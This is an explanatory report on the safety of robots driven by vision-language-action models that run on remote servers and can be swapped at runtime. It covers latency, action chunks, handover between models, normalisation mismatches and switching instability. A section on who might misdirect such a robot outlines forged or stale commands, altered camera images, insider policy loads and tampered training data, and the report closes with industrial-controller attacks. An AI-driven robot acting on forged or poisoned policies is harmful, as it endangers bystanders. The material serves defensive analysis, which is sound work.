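# Safety risks of robots whose control policies run remotely and can be swapped at runtime

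## How a model on another machine moves a robot

A robot's control policy is the program that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. For decades, engineers have written this program by hand for factory robots and run it on a small computer inside the machine. Many newer robots use a large neural network instead. One common kind, the vision-language-action model (VLA), takes camera images and a written instruction ("put the tape in the box") and outputs movements. Developers train it on recordings of people or robots doing tasks, so nobody has written down what it will do in a given kitchen or warehouse.

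Such a network can run outside the robot on a policy server, a separate computer in the same building or in a distant data centre. The server receives the robot's camera images and sends back movement commands over a network connection. Its operator can also load a different policy while the robot stays in service. Anyone who controls the server, the connection or the route by which new policies arrive effectively controls the robot, which may be a $300 tabletop arm or a wheel loader filling dump trucks.

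### Which computer does what

A controller built into the robot drives the motors, because a round trip over a network takes too long for the remote model to do it. In *Speculative Policy Orchestration* (Nguyen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study of cloud-controlled robot arms, this controller adjusts the torque at each joint 500 to 1,000 times a second. The policy runs in the cloud and sends the controller targets, such as the speed each joint should have next, 10 to 50 times a second.

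The lower layer keeps the arm steady between targets. Nguyen and colleagues write that it "safely remains" on the robot. They are right about stable motion, but the layer offers little protection against a bad target. Unless somebody has added other kinds of limits, a torque controller tracks a movement into a bystander's chest as accurately as one into an empty box.

Humanoids often have a third layer on top. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement: a vision-language model interprets the request and plans, a VLA turns the plan into commands, and a whole-body controller carries out the coordinated motion. The paper's own system removes the middle layer, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, a general-purpose model, picks from a library of ready-made skills such as walking somewhere, picking something up or opening a drawer. With this system, a Unitree G1 humanoid tidied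 a kitchen that was new to it. The paper calls the top model "plug-and-play", so the swapped model may be a network built for robots or the same model that answers questions in a chat window.

The layers also differ in how much delay they tolerate. *TWIRL #23*, a robot-learning newsletter (Carr, 2026), gives target times of 1 to 10 seconds for deliberation, 30 to 100 milliseconds for perception and 1 to 10 milliseconds for reflexes, and adds that reflexes barely exist yet in general-purpose robots. Slow planning can run on a distant server without much loss. The lack of reflexes matters more, because a robot that cannot react fast enough to dodge a thrown ball also has no fast way of its own to correct the remote model's mistakes.

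### One cycle, step by step

*Remote inference* ("inference" means running a trained model), a documentation page from the streaming software company LiveKit, divides the control loop into three stages: the robot sends sensor data to the cloud, a model there computes the next action, and commands are sent back to the robot.

The robot sends the policy server a picture from each camera, the position of every joint, and the instruction. The images make up nearly all of the traffic. *Offload or Overload* (Pohland, Foukas and colleagues, 2026), a measurement study from UC Berkeley and Microsoft, found that one pair of small arms needed about 100 megabits a second to stream three modest cameras (640 by 480 pixels, 30 frames a second) without loss of quality.

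The server feeds the images, joint positions and instruction to the model. Many current VLAs use flow matching, in which the model starts with random numbers and refines them over a few steps into a short sequence of future movements. The server sends this sequence, called an action chunk, in one message. π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, is designed for 50 movements a second, so a chunk of 50 movements covers one second.

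The robot stores the chunk in a buffer. Every 20 milliseconds, the local controller takes the next movement from the buffer and drives the motors to carry it out. Well before the buffer is empty, the robot sends a new set of images, and the server computes the next chunk while the arm is still carrying out the current one.

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) calls the length of a chunk the prediction horizon, H. The execution horizon, s, is the number of movements the robot carries out before it switches to a newer chunk, and the remaining movements are a reserve. Often s is about half of H; Pohland and colleagues used chunks of 50 and executed 20.

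Chunks make motion coherent, since a model that made a new decision every 20 milliseconds might switch back and forth between two ways of grasping a cup. They also cover network delays, because the robot can keep moving while it waits for the next chunk. However, nothing corrects the motion while a chunk plays, which engineers call open-loop control. Nguyen and colleagues warn that dangerous forces can build up if the arm hits something unexpected mid-chunk and continues the planned motion.

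### What a fifth of a second costs

Black and colleagues count delay in control steps. If the controller takes a new action every Δt seconds and a chunk takes δ seconds to arrive, the delay is d = ⌊δ/Δt⌋, the number of whole steps that pass before it arrives. For a remote policy, δ has to include network travel time.

Getting d down to zero is nearly impossible with current VLAs. On a good desktop graphics card, an RTX 4090, the first stage of π0's computation alone takes 46 milliseconds, which is already two steps at 50 Hz. Its developers list 13 milliseconds of network delay for remote use, over a cable in perfect conditions; Black and colleagues think more than 20 is realistic. OpenVLA, an older and larger model, took 321 milliseconds, or 16 steps, on a data-centre card even after its developers had tuned it for speed.

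With a total delay of 200 milliseconds, the upper end of what Pohland and colleagues expected in their own tests, d is 10 at 50 Hz. When the chunk arrives, the planned times for its first ten movements have already passed. A tool moving at half a metre per second has travelled 10 centimetres since the camera took the picture the model used to plan. That hardly matters for folding a towel, but in the Berkeley and Microsoft tests, an error of only a few centimetres was enough for a robot to drop a roll of tape when taking it from another gripper.

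Suppose the link fails just after a chunk has arrived. If the robot plays the whole chunk from its first movement, it keeps moving for one second, and the tool can travel 50 centimetres without fresh input. By the end, the image used to plan the motion is 1.2 seconds old. If the robot skips the ten expired movements, it stops after 40 centimetres. These distances are upper bounds, because an arm seldom moves at constant speed in one direction. Software that stops the arm as soon as messages stop arriving would shorten them, while longer chunks would increase them. *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026), an industry analysis, reports that DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, plans 1.6 seconds of motion at a time. At the same speed, the tool could travel 80 centimetres in that time.

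By the same calculation, a single corrupted or forged chunk can move the robot for up to a second if nothing on the robot checks what arrives. The sender does not have to stay connected during that time.

Delays on real networks are often longer than 200 milliseconds. Nguyen and colleagues cite delays from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds when a robot passes from one 5G or Wi-Fi transmitter to the next, or when the network is congested. During these delays, the buffer empties, the local controller has no target, and the robot's motion becomes jerky or stops.

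### Stale chunks and real-time chunking

A chunk is stale when the scene has changed since the model computed it. The simplest remedy is for the robot to finish a chunk, stand still, send new images and wait for the next chunk before moving again. Black and colleagues describe this as the default in much of the earlier work. It causes visible pauses between chunks, and the resulting stop-and-go motion was not in the robot's training data.

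Computing the next chunk early avoids the pauses, but the two chunks may not join smoothly. Black and colleagues give the example of an arm approaching an obstacle. The old chunk would take the arm above the obstacle, while the new one, computed from a slightly later image, would take it below. Either path avoids the obstacle, but switching between them midway requires a violent acceleration. Averaging the two, an older technique, aims the arm at the obstacle between them.

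Their answer, real-time chunking, treats the new chunk like a photograph with a missing part. The robot is certain to carry out the first d movements of the old plan before the new one can arrive, so the algorithm freezes those and has the model fill in the rest so that it fits. It does this by steering the flow-matching steps towards the old plan, with a weight for each position i in the chunk:

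- Wᵢ = 1 for the first d positions, which are frozen;
- Wᵢ = cᵢ(e^cᵢ − 1)/(e − 1) for the positions between d and H − s, where cᵢ = (H − s − i)/(H − s − d + 1);
- Wᵢ = 0 for the last s positions, which the old plan did not cover.

With a chunk of 50 movements, a delay of 10 and an execution horizon of 25, the weight is 1 for the first ten movements. It then falls from 0.85 at the eleventh to 0.19 midway through the overlap and almost zero at the end. The second half of the chunk is entirely new. The robot therefore keeps to its old plan for the next fraction of a second, and the new plan can differ more from the old one further ahead.

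In tests with π0.5, the successor of π0, on six two-armed tasks, the method coped with delays of more than 300 milliseconds, even when striking a match, and made the same motion 20% faster than stopping and waiting. It needs no retraining. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) reports that it cuts reaction time from the 1,000 milliseconds of a full chunk to between 50 and 70. These figures cover only π0's computing time, so a remote robot's reaction time would also include network delay. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) notes that the steering itself takes computing time, and proposes training the model to handle delay instead.

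The method has two limits that matter for safety. First, it requires d ≤ s ≤ H − d, so the delay cannot exceed half a chunk, or half a second in the example, and the outages that Nguyen and colleagues cite last much longer. Second, the robot carries out the frozen movements regardless of what the newest picture shows. If a hand enters the workspace just after the robot has sent its images, the arm will still make ten movements from the old plan, covering about 10 centimetres, and then continue with a chunk computed from images that don't show the hand.

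### Why developers offload anyway

Despite these reasons to keep the model on the robot, many developers run it on another machine. *Offload or Overload* is the most thorough measurement of why. Pohland and colleagues tested three robots: a pair of SO-101 arms, a $2,000 wheeled TurtleBot 4 and a $25,000 Stretch 3, a mobile robot with a gripper. They ran the robots' software on three onboard computers from NVIDIA's Jetson line (Orin Nano, Orin AGX and Thor), on two kinds of machine nearby, and on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, in Microsoft's cloud. The robots connected over Wi-Fi and a private 5G network.

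Memory was the first limit on running the models on the robot itself. A robot that maps a building, plans, avoids obstacles and handles objects needs the models for all these tasks loaded at once, which took about 50 GB. In the study, the Nano had 8 GB of memory and the Orin AGX had 32 GB. Only the Thor, with 128 GB, could hold all the models, and DreamZero alone took more than 120 GB.

Pohland and colleagues next tested speed, giving the SO-101 arms 70 seconds to pass a roll of tape from one gripper to the other and put it in a box. They ran the task twenty times on each computer, with π0.5 controlling the arms and real-time chunking switched on.

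| Computer running π0.5 | Time to produce a chunk | Success | Average length of a successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, in the cloud | about 60 ms | 80% | about 34 s |
| Jetson Thor, on board | 144 ms | 80% | about 34 s |
| Jetson Orin AGX, on board | 440 ms | 30% | about 42 s |

On the Orin, the arms moved in jerks because they used up their buffered movements before new ones were ready. The drop from sixteen successes in twenty to six is too large to be explained by chance. But the Thor did as well as the cloud, so for this task the results support a better onboard computer just as much as a remote one. The Thor's remaining drawbacks are its price and power consumption.

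An onboard computer can use much of a small robot's battery. The Stretch 3 carries 216 watt-hours, and its motors and sensors draw about 30 watts. With a 6-watt Raspberry Pi that only relays data, it would run for six hours. Pohland and colleagues estimate that a large onboard computer would shorten that by several hours. For humanoids, Chiam and colleagues compare a battery of about 2 kilowatt-hours with a single data-centre chip that draws 1.2 to 1.4 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. No humanoid can carry such a chip, and a model of DreamZero's size needs two to run in real time, so a developer who wants that has to run the model on another machine.

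Offloading then brings back the delay. Pohland and colleagues added a random network lag averaging 10 milliseconds each way, with a standard deviation of 15, while π0.5 ran on a nearby workstation. Success fell from 80% to 70%. If that comparison also used twenty runs, the difference is only two runs, which is weak evidence. Moving the model to the faster A100 brought success back to 80%. The navigation result is more troubling. Under the same lag, a robot rounding a corner avoided a hidden obstacle in 80% of runs, compared with 100% on a good connection.

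The remaining advantage of a remote server is that several robots can share it. One A100 could serve four robots running π0.5 about as quickly as four separate Thors could. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a newer server with eight chips could serve 56 robots running DreamZero. Sharing saves hardware, but it also makes the robots depend on the same machine. When Pohland and colleagues ran a mapping program on the same A100 as π0.5, the model took 75% to 230% longer to respond, depending on how the two programs shared the chip. One robot's workload can therefore slow another's reactions, and an intruder on a server shared by dozens of robots would reach all of them at once.

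Most of the study's researchers work for Microsoft, which sells cloud computing. *Offloaded inference for real-world physical AI robotics* (Ananthanarayanan, Balkwill, Foukas and colleagues, 2026), a post on the company's blog, presents the work as a case for moving models off the robot, but the measurements are more balanced.

### Commercial practice, and the case for staying on board

This kind of remote control is already a product. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced on 13 October that outside companies could use its latest models through a beta service. A customer uploads recordings of a task, Physical Intelligence adapts a model on its own computers, and the customer's robot gets its actions through a gateway the company hosts. After four days of this work, a small firm called Almond had a two-armed robot smoothing the edges of machine parts.

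Physical Intelligence's partners include Actor, whose autonomous wheel loader loads a dump truck on a commercial job in Utah with nobody in the cab. Most of the applications Physical Intelligence presents ran on cloud-hosted models, but the company doesn't say whether the loader was one of them. It says some users had trouble with network connectivity. It also advertises that it can update the underlying models rapidly, which benefits customers but also gives the company an ongoing ability to change how their machines move.

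Figure, by contrast, runs its Helix model entirely on its humanoids, as Chiam and colleagues note, and Google DeepMind (2026) offers a version of its Gemini Robotics VLA for computers on the robot. Running the model onboard makes sense in a home, where the robot maker can't control how busy the Wi-Fi is. Pohland and colleagues measured Wi-Fi delays of a few milliseconds on an idle network and tens of milliseconds on a busy one. Chiam and colleagues expect Sunday, which makes a household robot called Memo, to favour models small enough to run onboard while Memo's tasks stay narrow.

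Robots can do very well at narrow tasks. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports a 99.1% success rate over 785 attempts at folding laundry in unfamiliar surroundings. According to a Chinese press report, *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026), the company's robot Memo handled 1,860 garments in 20 homes that autumn and needed no human steering for 99.8% of its working time.

Onboard computing is also catching up quickly. 智东西's *上海AI独角兽，开源具身端侧推理引擎，延迟降至26ms* (2026) reported that a Chinese group released software in September 2026 that cut π0.5's response time on a Jetson Thor from 278 milliseconds to under 26. The new time is less than half what the A100 needed in *Offload or Overload*, though the software runs the model at reduced numerical precision and the two set-ups differ. In December, *Robotics & physical AI* on the news site AIAIAI.FYI carried a company's announcement of a compressed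 π0.5 that fits on an 8-gigabyte Jetson. For models of this size, speed is no longer much of a reason to offload, but larger models, shared hardware and easy updates are still reasons.

An onboard policy removes the network from the control cycle, so the robot no longer receives stale chunks over a slow link or chunks forged in transit. The update path remains, so an outside party still acts on the robot, but once per update instead of several times a second. Sunday looks forward to every improvement spreading across its fleet, and a harmful change would spread by the same route.

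### Who might misdirect such a robot

When a robot receives a well-formed list of joint targets, the list alone does not identify who or what is behind it. Misdirection can come from at least five sources, which are worth distinguishing because a defence against one can be useless against another.

An outsider must gain access to the server, the connection, the update path or the robot. A flaw in the policy server of LeRobot, a widely used open-source robotics library, offered one such way in. Even without forging commands, an outsider could alter camera images so that a sound policy makes the wrong movement, or slow the connection, which can be enough to make a robot clumsy.

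An insider, such as an engineer at the robot's maker, the hosting company or the site where the robot works, may be able to use valid credentials to load a policy. Encrypting the connection does not prevent this.

A policy's maker or host may itself create a risk by changing the policy for commercial reasons, under government orders, or after a sale to new owners. A customer who rents actions from a gateway has little way to notice the change except by watching the robot.

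A faulty update is unintentional. A new model may do better on average but worse at the one task a site depends on, or it may arrive with settings meant for a different robot arm. I expect this to be the most common of the five, if only because every developer ships updates and few have people trying to harm them.

The last source of dangerous movements is the model itself. Even when the right file runs on the right server over a secure connection, it can produce a dangerous movement because the scene is unlike anything in its training data or because somebody tampered with that data. When a general-purpose model such as GPT Astra directs the robot and misinterprets an instruction, the robot also physically acts on that mistake.

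## What changes when one control policy replaces another

An intruder, an insider, a host or a careless engineer can each misdirect a robot by replacing its control policy. Most runtime swaps are ordinary maintenance, and they happen often enough that an owner can easily miss one. Even a well-meant swap can cause unintended changes in how a robot moves, sometimes without any change to the network's weights.

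### Four kinds of swap

The least visible kind of replacement happens entirely on the provider's side. The robot keeps sending requests to the same address under the same model name, but a different network computes the reply. Google (2026) keeps a public log of such changes to its Gemini models. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August and, eight weeks later, began routing all requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google recommends that customers name a specific stable model, because these "usually don't change", but 3.7 Flash was a stable model, so following this advice would not have prevented the switch. Customers can instead use a name ending in "latest", which "will get hot-swapped" at every release after two weeks' notice by email.

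A model like this would plan a robot's tasks and leave control of the joints to other software, as GPT Astra does in *HomeBody*. Google releases and retires its robot-planning models, Gemini Robotics-ER, just as quickly. Users of version 1.5 had 16 days' notice before Google shut it down in April 2026, and users of version 1.6 had about a month's notice that summer. Both versions were previews, but Google lets customers use previews in production.

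The robot's own software can also choose the policy. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on the open-source library, includes example code in which a short program on the robot's computer gives the address of a policy server and the name of the checkpoint to load. Editing one line of the program changes which policy controls the arm. The checkpoint name refers to an online folder whose contents can change, so whoever maintains the folder can change the policy too. *VLAgents* (Jülg, Gamal and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy server that makes such changes easier still by putting seven policies behind one interface with three functions: load the model, reset it, and compute an action.

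A maker can also send a new policy to a whole fleet. Each robot can stand still while it loads the file, which removes some of the danger.

Control can pass from one policy to another in the middle of a task. For example, a robot might run a small model on board and switch to a large remote one only when it needs help.

### Handing over when failure is likely

In *VLA Handover*, Nishio (2026) built a system that switches between a small model and a large one, and tested it in simulation. Nishio used both models without retraining them: SmolVLA, which is light enough to run on a robot's own computer, and π0.5, which ran on a server.

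A program on the robot computes two warning scores each time the small model produces a chunk. The first rises when the model's internal representation of the scene is unlike any from its successful runs. The second measures how widely sixteen chunks generated from the same images scatter, since wide scatter indicates uncertainty about what to do. The program raises an alert only when both scores pass their thresholds, because either one can rise in a run that is going well.

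After an alert, the arm opens its gripper, rises, and returns to its starting position, which takes up to four seconds. The robot then sends its current images to the server and holds still until the first chunk arrives. The large model keeps control until the run ends, and the design has no step for handing control back.

Nishio ran the system on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in four groups, with 300 or 500 runs per group.

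| LIBERO group | Small model alone | Handover | Handover without the arm reset | Large model alone | Requests saved by handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 83.8% | 94.4% | 89.0% | 96.8% | 77% |
| Goal | 76.3% | 91.0% | 77.7% | 94.0% | 60% |
| Spatial | 67.3% | 89.7% | 80.0% | 94.0% | 49% |
| Long | 35.0% | 63.6% | 48.4% | 93.2% | 34% |

In the first three groups, the robot did nearly as well as when it used the large model throughout, and it sent far fewer requests. Nishio estimates that on the Object tasks, one server could support about 12 robots instead of 2. Successful runs took longer, averaging 8.5 seconds instead of 7.0.

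The column without the reset matters most for safety. On the Goal tasks, a handover without the reset barely improved on the small model, although the large model would have completed 94% of those tasks from the start. A better policy may not be able to recover if it takes over in a bad position. The long tasks had the same problem even with the reset. The robot switched to the large model in 71% of those runs, and the large model completed only about half of them.

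A needless swap can also cause a run to fail when it would otherwise have succeeded. When Nishio replaced the alert with a handover at a fixed time on the Object tasks, the handover interrupted 97 runs that the small model would have completed, and 25 of them failed. The alert at its normal setting interrupted 28 such runs, and none failed. At a far more sensitive setting, it interrupted 382, and 75 failed.

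The simulation was safer than a real deployment in two ways. It paused while the robot waited for the server, so nothing in the scene could move. And opening the gripper could only drop a simulated bowl, whereas a real robot that did so might break a glass or drop a heavy part on somebody's foot.

### Same weights, different robot

Engineers usually identify a policy by its checkpoint. If the hash of the file (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) matches the one they tested, they treat it as the same policy. Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, argues that this checks the wrong object, because the network's output isn't yet a movement. Tai defines the executable policy as five parts, (f, I, Z, U, C):

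- f is the trained network, stored in the checkpoint.
- I is the program that prepares the images and the instruction for it.
- Z is the form in which the network expresses an action, usually numbers on a standard scale.
- U converts those numbers into physical units.
- C is the set of conventions the controller follows, such as which number means "close the gripper" and how long to hold each command.

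If h is everything the robot has observed so far, the network produces z = f(I(h)), and the controller receives the action a = C(U(z)). Two deployments are equivalent only if they give the same probabilities of physical actions for every possible history h. Testing cannot establish this directly because there are too many possible histories. The deployments are equivalent if all five parts match, but if any part differs, the old test results no longer apply until someone shows that the difference is harmless.

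Tai concentrates on U. Joints and grippers have different ranges, so developers rescale all movements to a common scale before training. They typically take the 1st and 99th percentiles of each kind of movement in the training data, q01 and q99, and map them to 0 and 1. At run time, U reverses this:

U(z) = q01 + z(q99 − q01)

Suppose the limits for one direction of motion are −0.5 and 0.5, and the network outputs 0.75. The robot moves by −0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.25. If the limits are −1 and 1, the same network with the same output moves the robot by −1 + 0.75 × 2 = 0.5, which is twice as far.

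Tai's displacement formula gives the error for any pair of settings, with c for the correct limits and w for the wrong ones:

Δ = (q01ʷ − q01ᶜ) + z[(q99ʷ − q01ʷ) − (q99ᶜ − q01ᶜ)]

At an output of 0.75, the error is −0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.25, which is the extra distance. At an output of 0.5, the error is zero because both settings convert 0.5 into no movement, so a robot holding still would appear to work normally even with the wrong limits. Limits of −0.4 and 0.6 would instead add 0.1 to every command, making the arm drift when it should be at rest.

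This mix-up is easy to make. The limits usually sit in a separate file, and a short text key selects which set to use, so an engineer who copies a configuration from a related project can copy the wrong key too. Retraining can cause the same fault. *FAN* (2026), a study of VLAs that keep learning after deployment, points out that recomputing the statistics on new data changes the physical meaning of a given prediction. An update that combines new weights with old statistics, or the reverse, would then be a different policy from the one its developers tested. Jülg and colleagues complain that LeRobot's server has no defined place for such conversions, which makes them hard to apply.

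To measure the effect, Tai took recorded demonstrations from LIBERO, converted them to the standard scale with the correct limits, and converted them back with limits from a related dataset. The simulated robot replayed them from the same starting position. On the Goal tasks, 28 of 30 recordings succeeded with the correct limits, and 2 of those 28 still succeeded with limits from the Long tasks. On the Spatial tasks, the same substitution cut successes from 26 of 26 to 0 of 26. The gripper commands didn't change, so a reversed gripper can't explain the failures.

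Even when Tai moved the limits only a quarter of the way towards the wrong values, successes fell to 17 of 28 on the Goal tasks and 9 of 26 on the Spatial tasks. A larger average displacement did not always cause more failures. On the Goal tasks, the set of limits with the smallest average displacement left 5 successes, while a set with a somewhat larger one left 8.

These tests replayed recorded actions in simulation, with no hardware and no network responding to the result. A live policy might correct the arm after new images showed it had gone too far, but it might also do worse once the arm reached positions unlike those in its training data. Failure here meant an unfinished task, which is often harmless, and Tai doesn't present the numbers as a forecast for real robots. They do show that a robot can move differently enough to fail even when the checkpoint hash matches.

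### What a manifest has to record

A manifest, the list that defines an approved policy, therefore has to cover much more than the checkpoint. Tai proposes the entries below, which are listed with examples of what an unnoticed change could do.

| Entry | Possible effect of an unnoticed change |
|---|---|
| Hash of the checkpoint | A different network drives the robot |
| Normalisation key, hash of the statistics, and which dimensions they apply to | Movements become larger, smaller or shifted |
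| Number of action dimensions | Commands reach the wrong joint, or none |
| Absolute or relative actions | "Go to 0.2" becomes "go 0.2 further" |
| Gripper convention | The hand opens when it should close |
| Control rate and how long each command lasts | The arm covers the wrong distance |
| How many movements of each chunk to execute | The arm moves for longer without fresh images |
| Image preparation, camera orientation and the joint readings supplied | The network misjudges where things are |
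| Rule for decoding the network's output into actions | The same output produces another movement |

Much of what changes with a control policy lies outside its weights. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) describes a set-up in which a vision-language-action model on a data-centre graphics card drove a seven-jointed Franka arm by sending a speed for each joint. The set-up converted the model's outputs with statistics from DROID, a public robot dataset. It also rounded the gripper command to fully open or fully closed, capped overly large actions, and executed 8 of every 10 actions at 15 per second. At 30 per second, each speed would last half as long, and the arm would move half as far.

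Tai's list omits the step that cuts off large actions, but should include it. If an update removes that step, the same network can command faster motion than anyone tested. The list should also include the stiffness settings of the local motor controller, since some policies come with their own, and the computer that runs the policy, since Pohland and colleagues found that a slow one can make the same policy clumsy. A compressed version of a model needs its own entry even if it keeps the original's name, because its weights are different.

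Someone still has to sign the manifest so that a robot can tell it from a forgery. Customers of a hosted service such as Physical Intelligence's have a harder problem because they never receive the checkpoint and so can't compute the manifest's first entry themselves. They depend on the provider to disclose a fixed version and keep serving it.

### The moment of switching

Even if the manifest describes the new policy correctly, a robot can have problems during the switch. Control engineers have known for decades that alternating between two stable controllers can produce an unstable system, and *Stability of bimodal planar linear switched systems* (2021) starts from this fact.

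An example from the control theorist Michael Branicky uses only two numbers, x and y, which can represent errors that a controller should bring to zero.

- Controller A: dx/dt = −x + 10y and dy/dt = −100x − y
- Controller B: dx/dt = −x + 100y and dy/dt = −10x − y

With either controller alone, the errors spiral in towards zero, shrinking by 18% on each turn. Controller A's spiral is about three times as tall as it is wide, and controller B's is about three times as wide as it is tall.

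The system starts at x = 1, y = 0 under controller A. After a quarter turn, x is zero and y is about −3. The system then switches to B, and after another quarter turn x is about −9 and y is zero. Two more switches complete the turn, which takes a fifth of a second in total and leaves an error of 82. Each switch comes just before the current spiral turns inwards, so the system follows only the outward parts of both spirals. *Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems* (2005) gives further examples with two stable components.

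The standard remedy is to switch less often. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2017) defines dwell time as the minimum time between one switch and the next. To find a safe value, engineers give each controller a Lyapunov function, a measure of error that always falls while that controller runs. Branicky developed this method for switched systems, and Daniel Liberzon's textbook *Switching in Systems and Control* covers it. Suppose each measure falls at least as fast as e^(−2λt), and that changing from one measure to the other at a switch raises the value by a factor of at most μ. Over one period of length τ, the error measure is then multiplied by no more than μe^(−2λτ). This is below 1, and the errors die away, if

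τ > ln μ / (2λ)

A suitable measure is 10x² + y² for controller A and x² + 10y² for controller B. Then λ = 1 and μ = 10, so if the dwell time exceeds 1.15 seconds, no pattern of switching can make the errors grow. The harmful pattern switched every 0.05 seconds. *Stabilizing switching signals for switched linear systems* (2013) gives the same bound for the average time between switches, which allows a few switches closer together as long as they are rare.

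Little of this mathematics transfers directly to a VLA. The theorem assumes that both controllers steer towards the same resting point, and folding a shirt has no such point. Nobody has a Lyapunov function for a network with billions of weights that takes camera images as input, so there is no λ or μ to put in the formula. This kind of instability takes repeated switching, so a single swap can't cause it. The warning applies to robots that go back and forth between policies. It could also apply while a provider gradually introduces a new model, if requests are spread over many servers and consecutive chunks come from different versions.

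One result in Nishio hints at the problem. A robot that took a chunk of actions from the server every 100 steps and ran the small model in between succeeded in 80.8% of runs, compared with 83.8% for the small model alone and 96.8% for the large one. The 3-point gap from the small model could be due to chance, and Nishio did not isolate the cause.

For a single swap, the greater danger is that the new policy takes over in a posture or at a speed that was not in its training. The clearest evidence comes from humanoids, because they can fall over. *RPG* (Xin, Bao and colleagues, 2026) trained separate policies for jumping, punching, kicking and swinging a sword. It then tested direct switches from each motion to every other, and restarts of each motion midway, with 20 trials for each of the 16 combinations. Success averaged 39%, ranging from 5% for a jump followed by a kick to 65% for a kick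 followed by a punch.

A second set of policies, trained with random interruptions, each learned to start from whatever position another had left the robot in. Success rose to between 70% and 95%. But the two sets followed their own motions about equally well, so testing each policy by itself wouldn't have shown the difference.

A careful handoff also helps. *BAT* (Baek, Kim and Ha, 2026) switches a humanoid between a steady controller and an agile one. Each controller takes its own recent actions as input, so at a switch the incoming one would receive a history of actions it would never have taken. *BAT* therefore clears that history and fills in the robot's current position. It also gradually closes the gap e between the current position and the new target, using the equation for a damped spring, ë + 2√k·ė + ke = 0, and blends the two controllers' stiffness settings.

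The software selects one of two controllers five times a second, but its training penalises excess switching. In simulation, the robot completed 85% of long motion sequences, compared with 52% and 29% when it used only one of the controllers. Switching can therefore make a robot much more reliable when its designers have planned for it.

If policies send actions in chunks, the robot's buffer may also still hold actions from the old policy when the swap happens. In *ActECC* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026), as in real-time chunking, a robot that receives a new chunk still carries out the movements it has already committed to. If a robot applied this rule to a swap, its first movements after the swap would still come from the old policy.

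The simplest protection is to swap policies only when the robot is standing still, with an empty gripper and an empty buffer. A fleet update can nearly always wait for that, but a handover prompted by imminent failure can't wait long. A provider that reroutes requests can't tell whether a robot is carrying something.

### How much retesting a swap needs

Google Cloud's *model versions* page tells customers to test all mission-critical features when they move to a new model. For a robot, this testing could take anywhere from a few seconds of computing to weeks of trials, depending on what has changed.

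If only the normalisation settings differ, an engineer can apply Tai's formula to recorded actions before the robot moves, without running the network. A large displacement is good reason to stop the deployment, but other faults are still possible when a small displacement rules this one out.

New weights need much more testing, because no formula predicts how a retrained network will behave. If a robot completes n runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that a new policy fails less than once in 100 runs therefore takes about 300 runs without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

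Detecting a decline is even harder. Suppose the old policy fails in 1% of runs and the new one in 2%. A tester would need roughly 2,300 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or nearly 40 hours of robot time per policy for a one-minute task. A factory with one task could do this within two weeks' notice, but the maker of a household robot with hundreds of tasks could not test them all on physical robots in that time and would have to rely mostly on simulation.

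When a robot carries several policies, the switches between them need to be tested separately. Success can depend on the order of the policies. In the first set from Xin and colleagues, switching from a kick to a punch worked in 65% of trials, and from a punch to a kick in 45%. Ten policies would have 90 ordered pairs. Waiting for switches to happen naturally would take too long, so testers can force them. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026) did this on a real humanoid, the LimX Oli, by manually triggering a recovery policy during acrobatic moves. The robot regained its stance in 17 of 19 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

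Testing everything after every swap would leave robots running with known faults for longer while they waited for the fix. How much testing is reasonable depends largely on what keeps people safe. If a separate computer on the robot limits speed and force, and the swap doesn't change it, earlier tests of those limits remain valid, and the new policy needs testing mainly for whether it does the job. If people are safe only because the network has learned to slow down near a hand, every new set of weights could change that behaviour, whether or not the law counts the updated robot as a new machine.

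Tests also need a baseline for comparison and a version to restore if the new policy fails. An owner can keep the old checkpoint and its manifest for both purposes, but a customer whose provider has rerouted the old name to a new model may no longer have access to the old one.

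## What attackers did to industrial controllers

For more than fifteen years, factories and utilities have faced unauthorised changes to the programs that run their machines. Robots have a much shorter record. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) knew of no major publicly documented attack on a humanoid when they reviewed humanoid security in *SoK*. The industrial cases are therefore the best evidence of what people do once they can change how a machine behaves.

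Most of these machines run on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that read sensors, run a program and set motors, valves and switches many times a second. In a waterworks, for example, PLCs switch pumps on and off to fill tanks, according to *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023), an alert from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Engineers often write the program in ladder logic, a diagram in which each rung links a condition to an action ("if the tank is full, stop the pump"). They write it on an engineering workstation, usually an ordinary PC, and load it onto the PLC over a network. Operators watch the process on other screens, which depend on what the PLC reports. Dangerous plants also have a safety controller. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* says this controller is supposed to run independently of the other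 equipment and shut the plant down if readings become hazardous.

A robot with a remote policy has rough counterparts to all of these parts. Its executable policy corresponds to the PLC's program, and the computers from which a developer ships updates correspond to the engineering workstation. The robot's status reports correspond to the operators' screens, and the limits enforced on the robot itself correspond to the safety controller.

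### Stuxnet's false readings

Stuxnet is a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges spin gas at very high speed. Journalists and former officials have attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged it.

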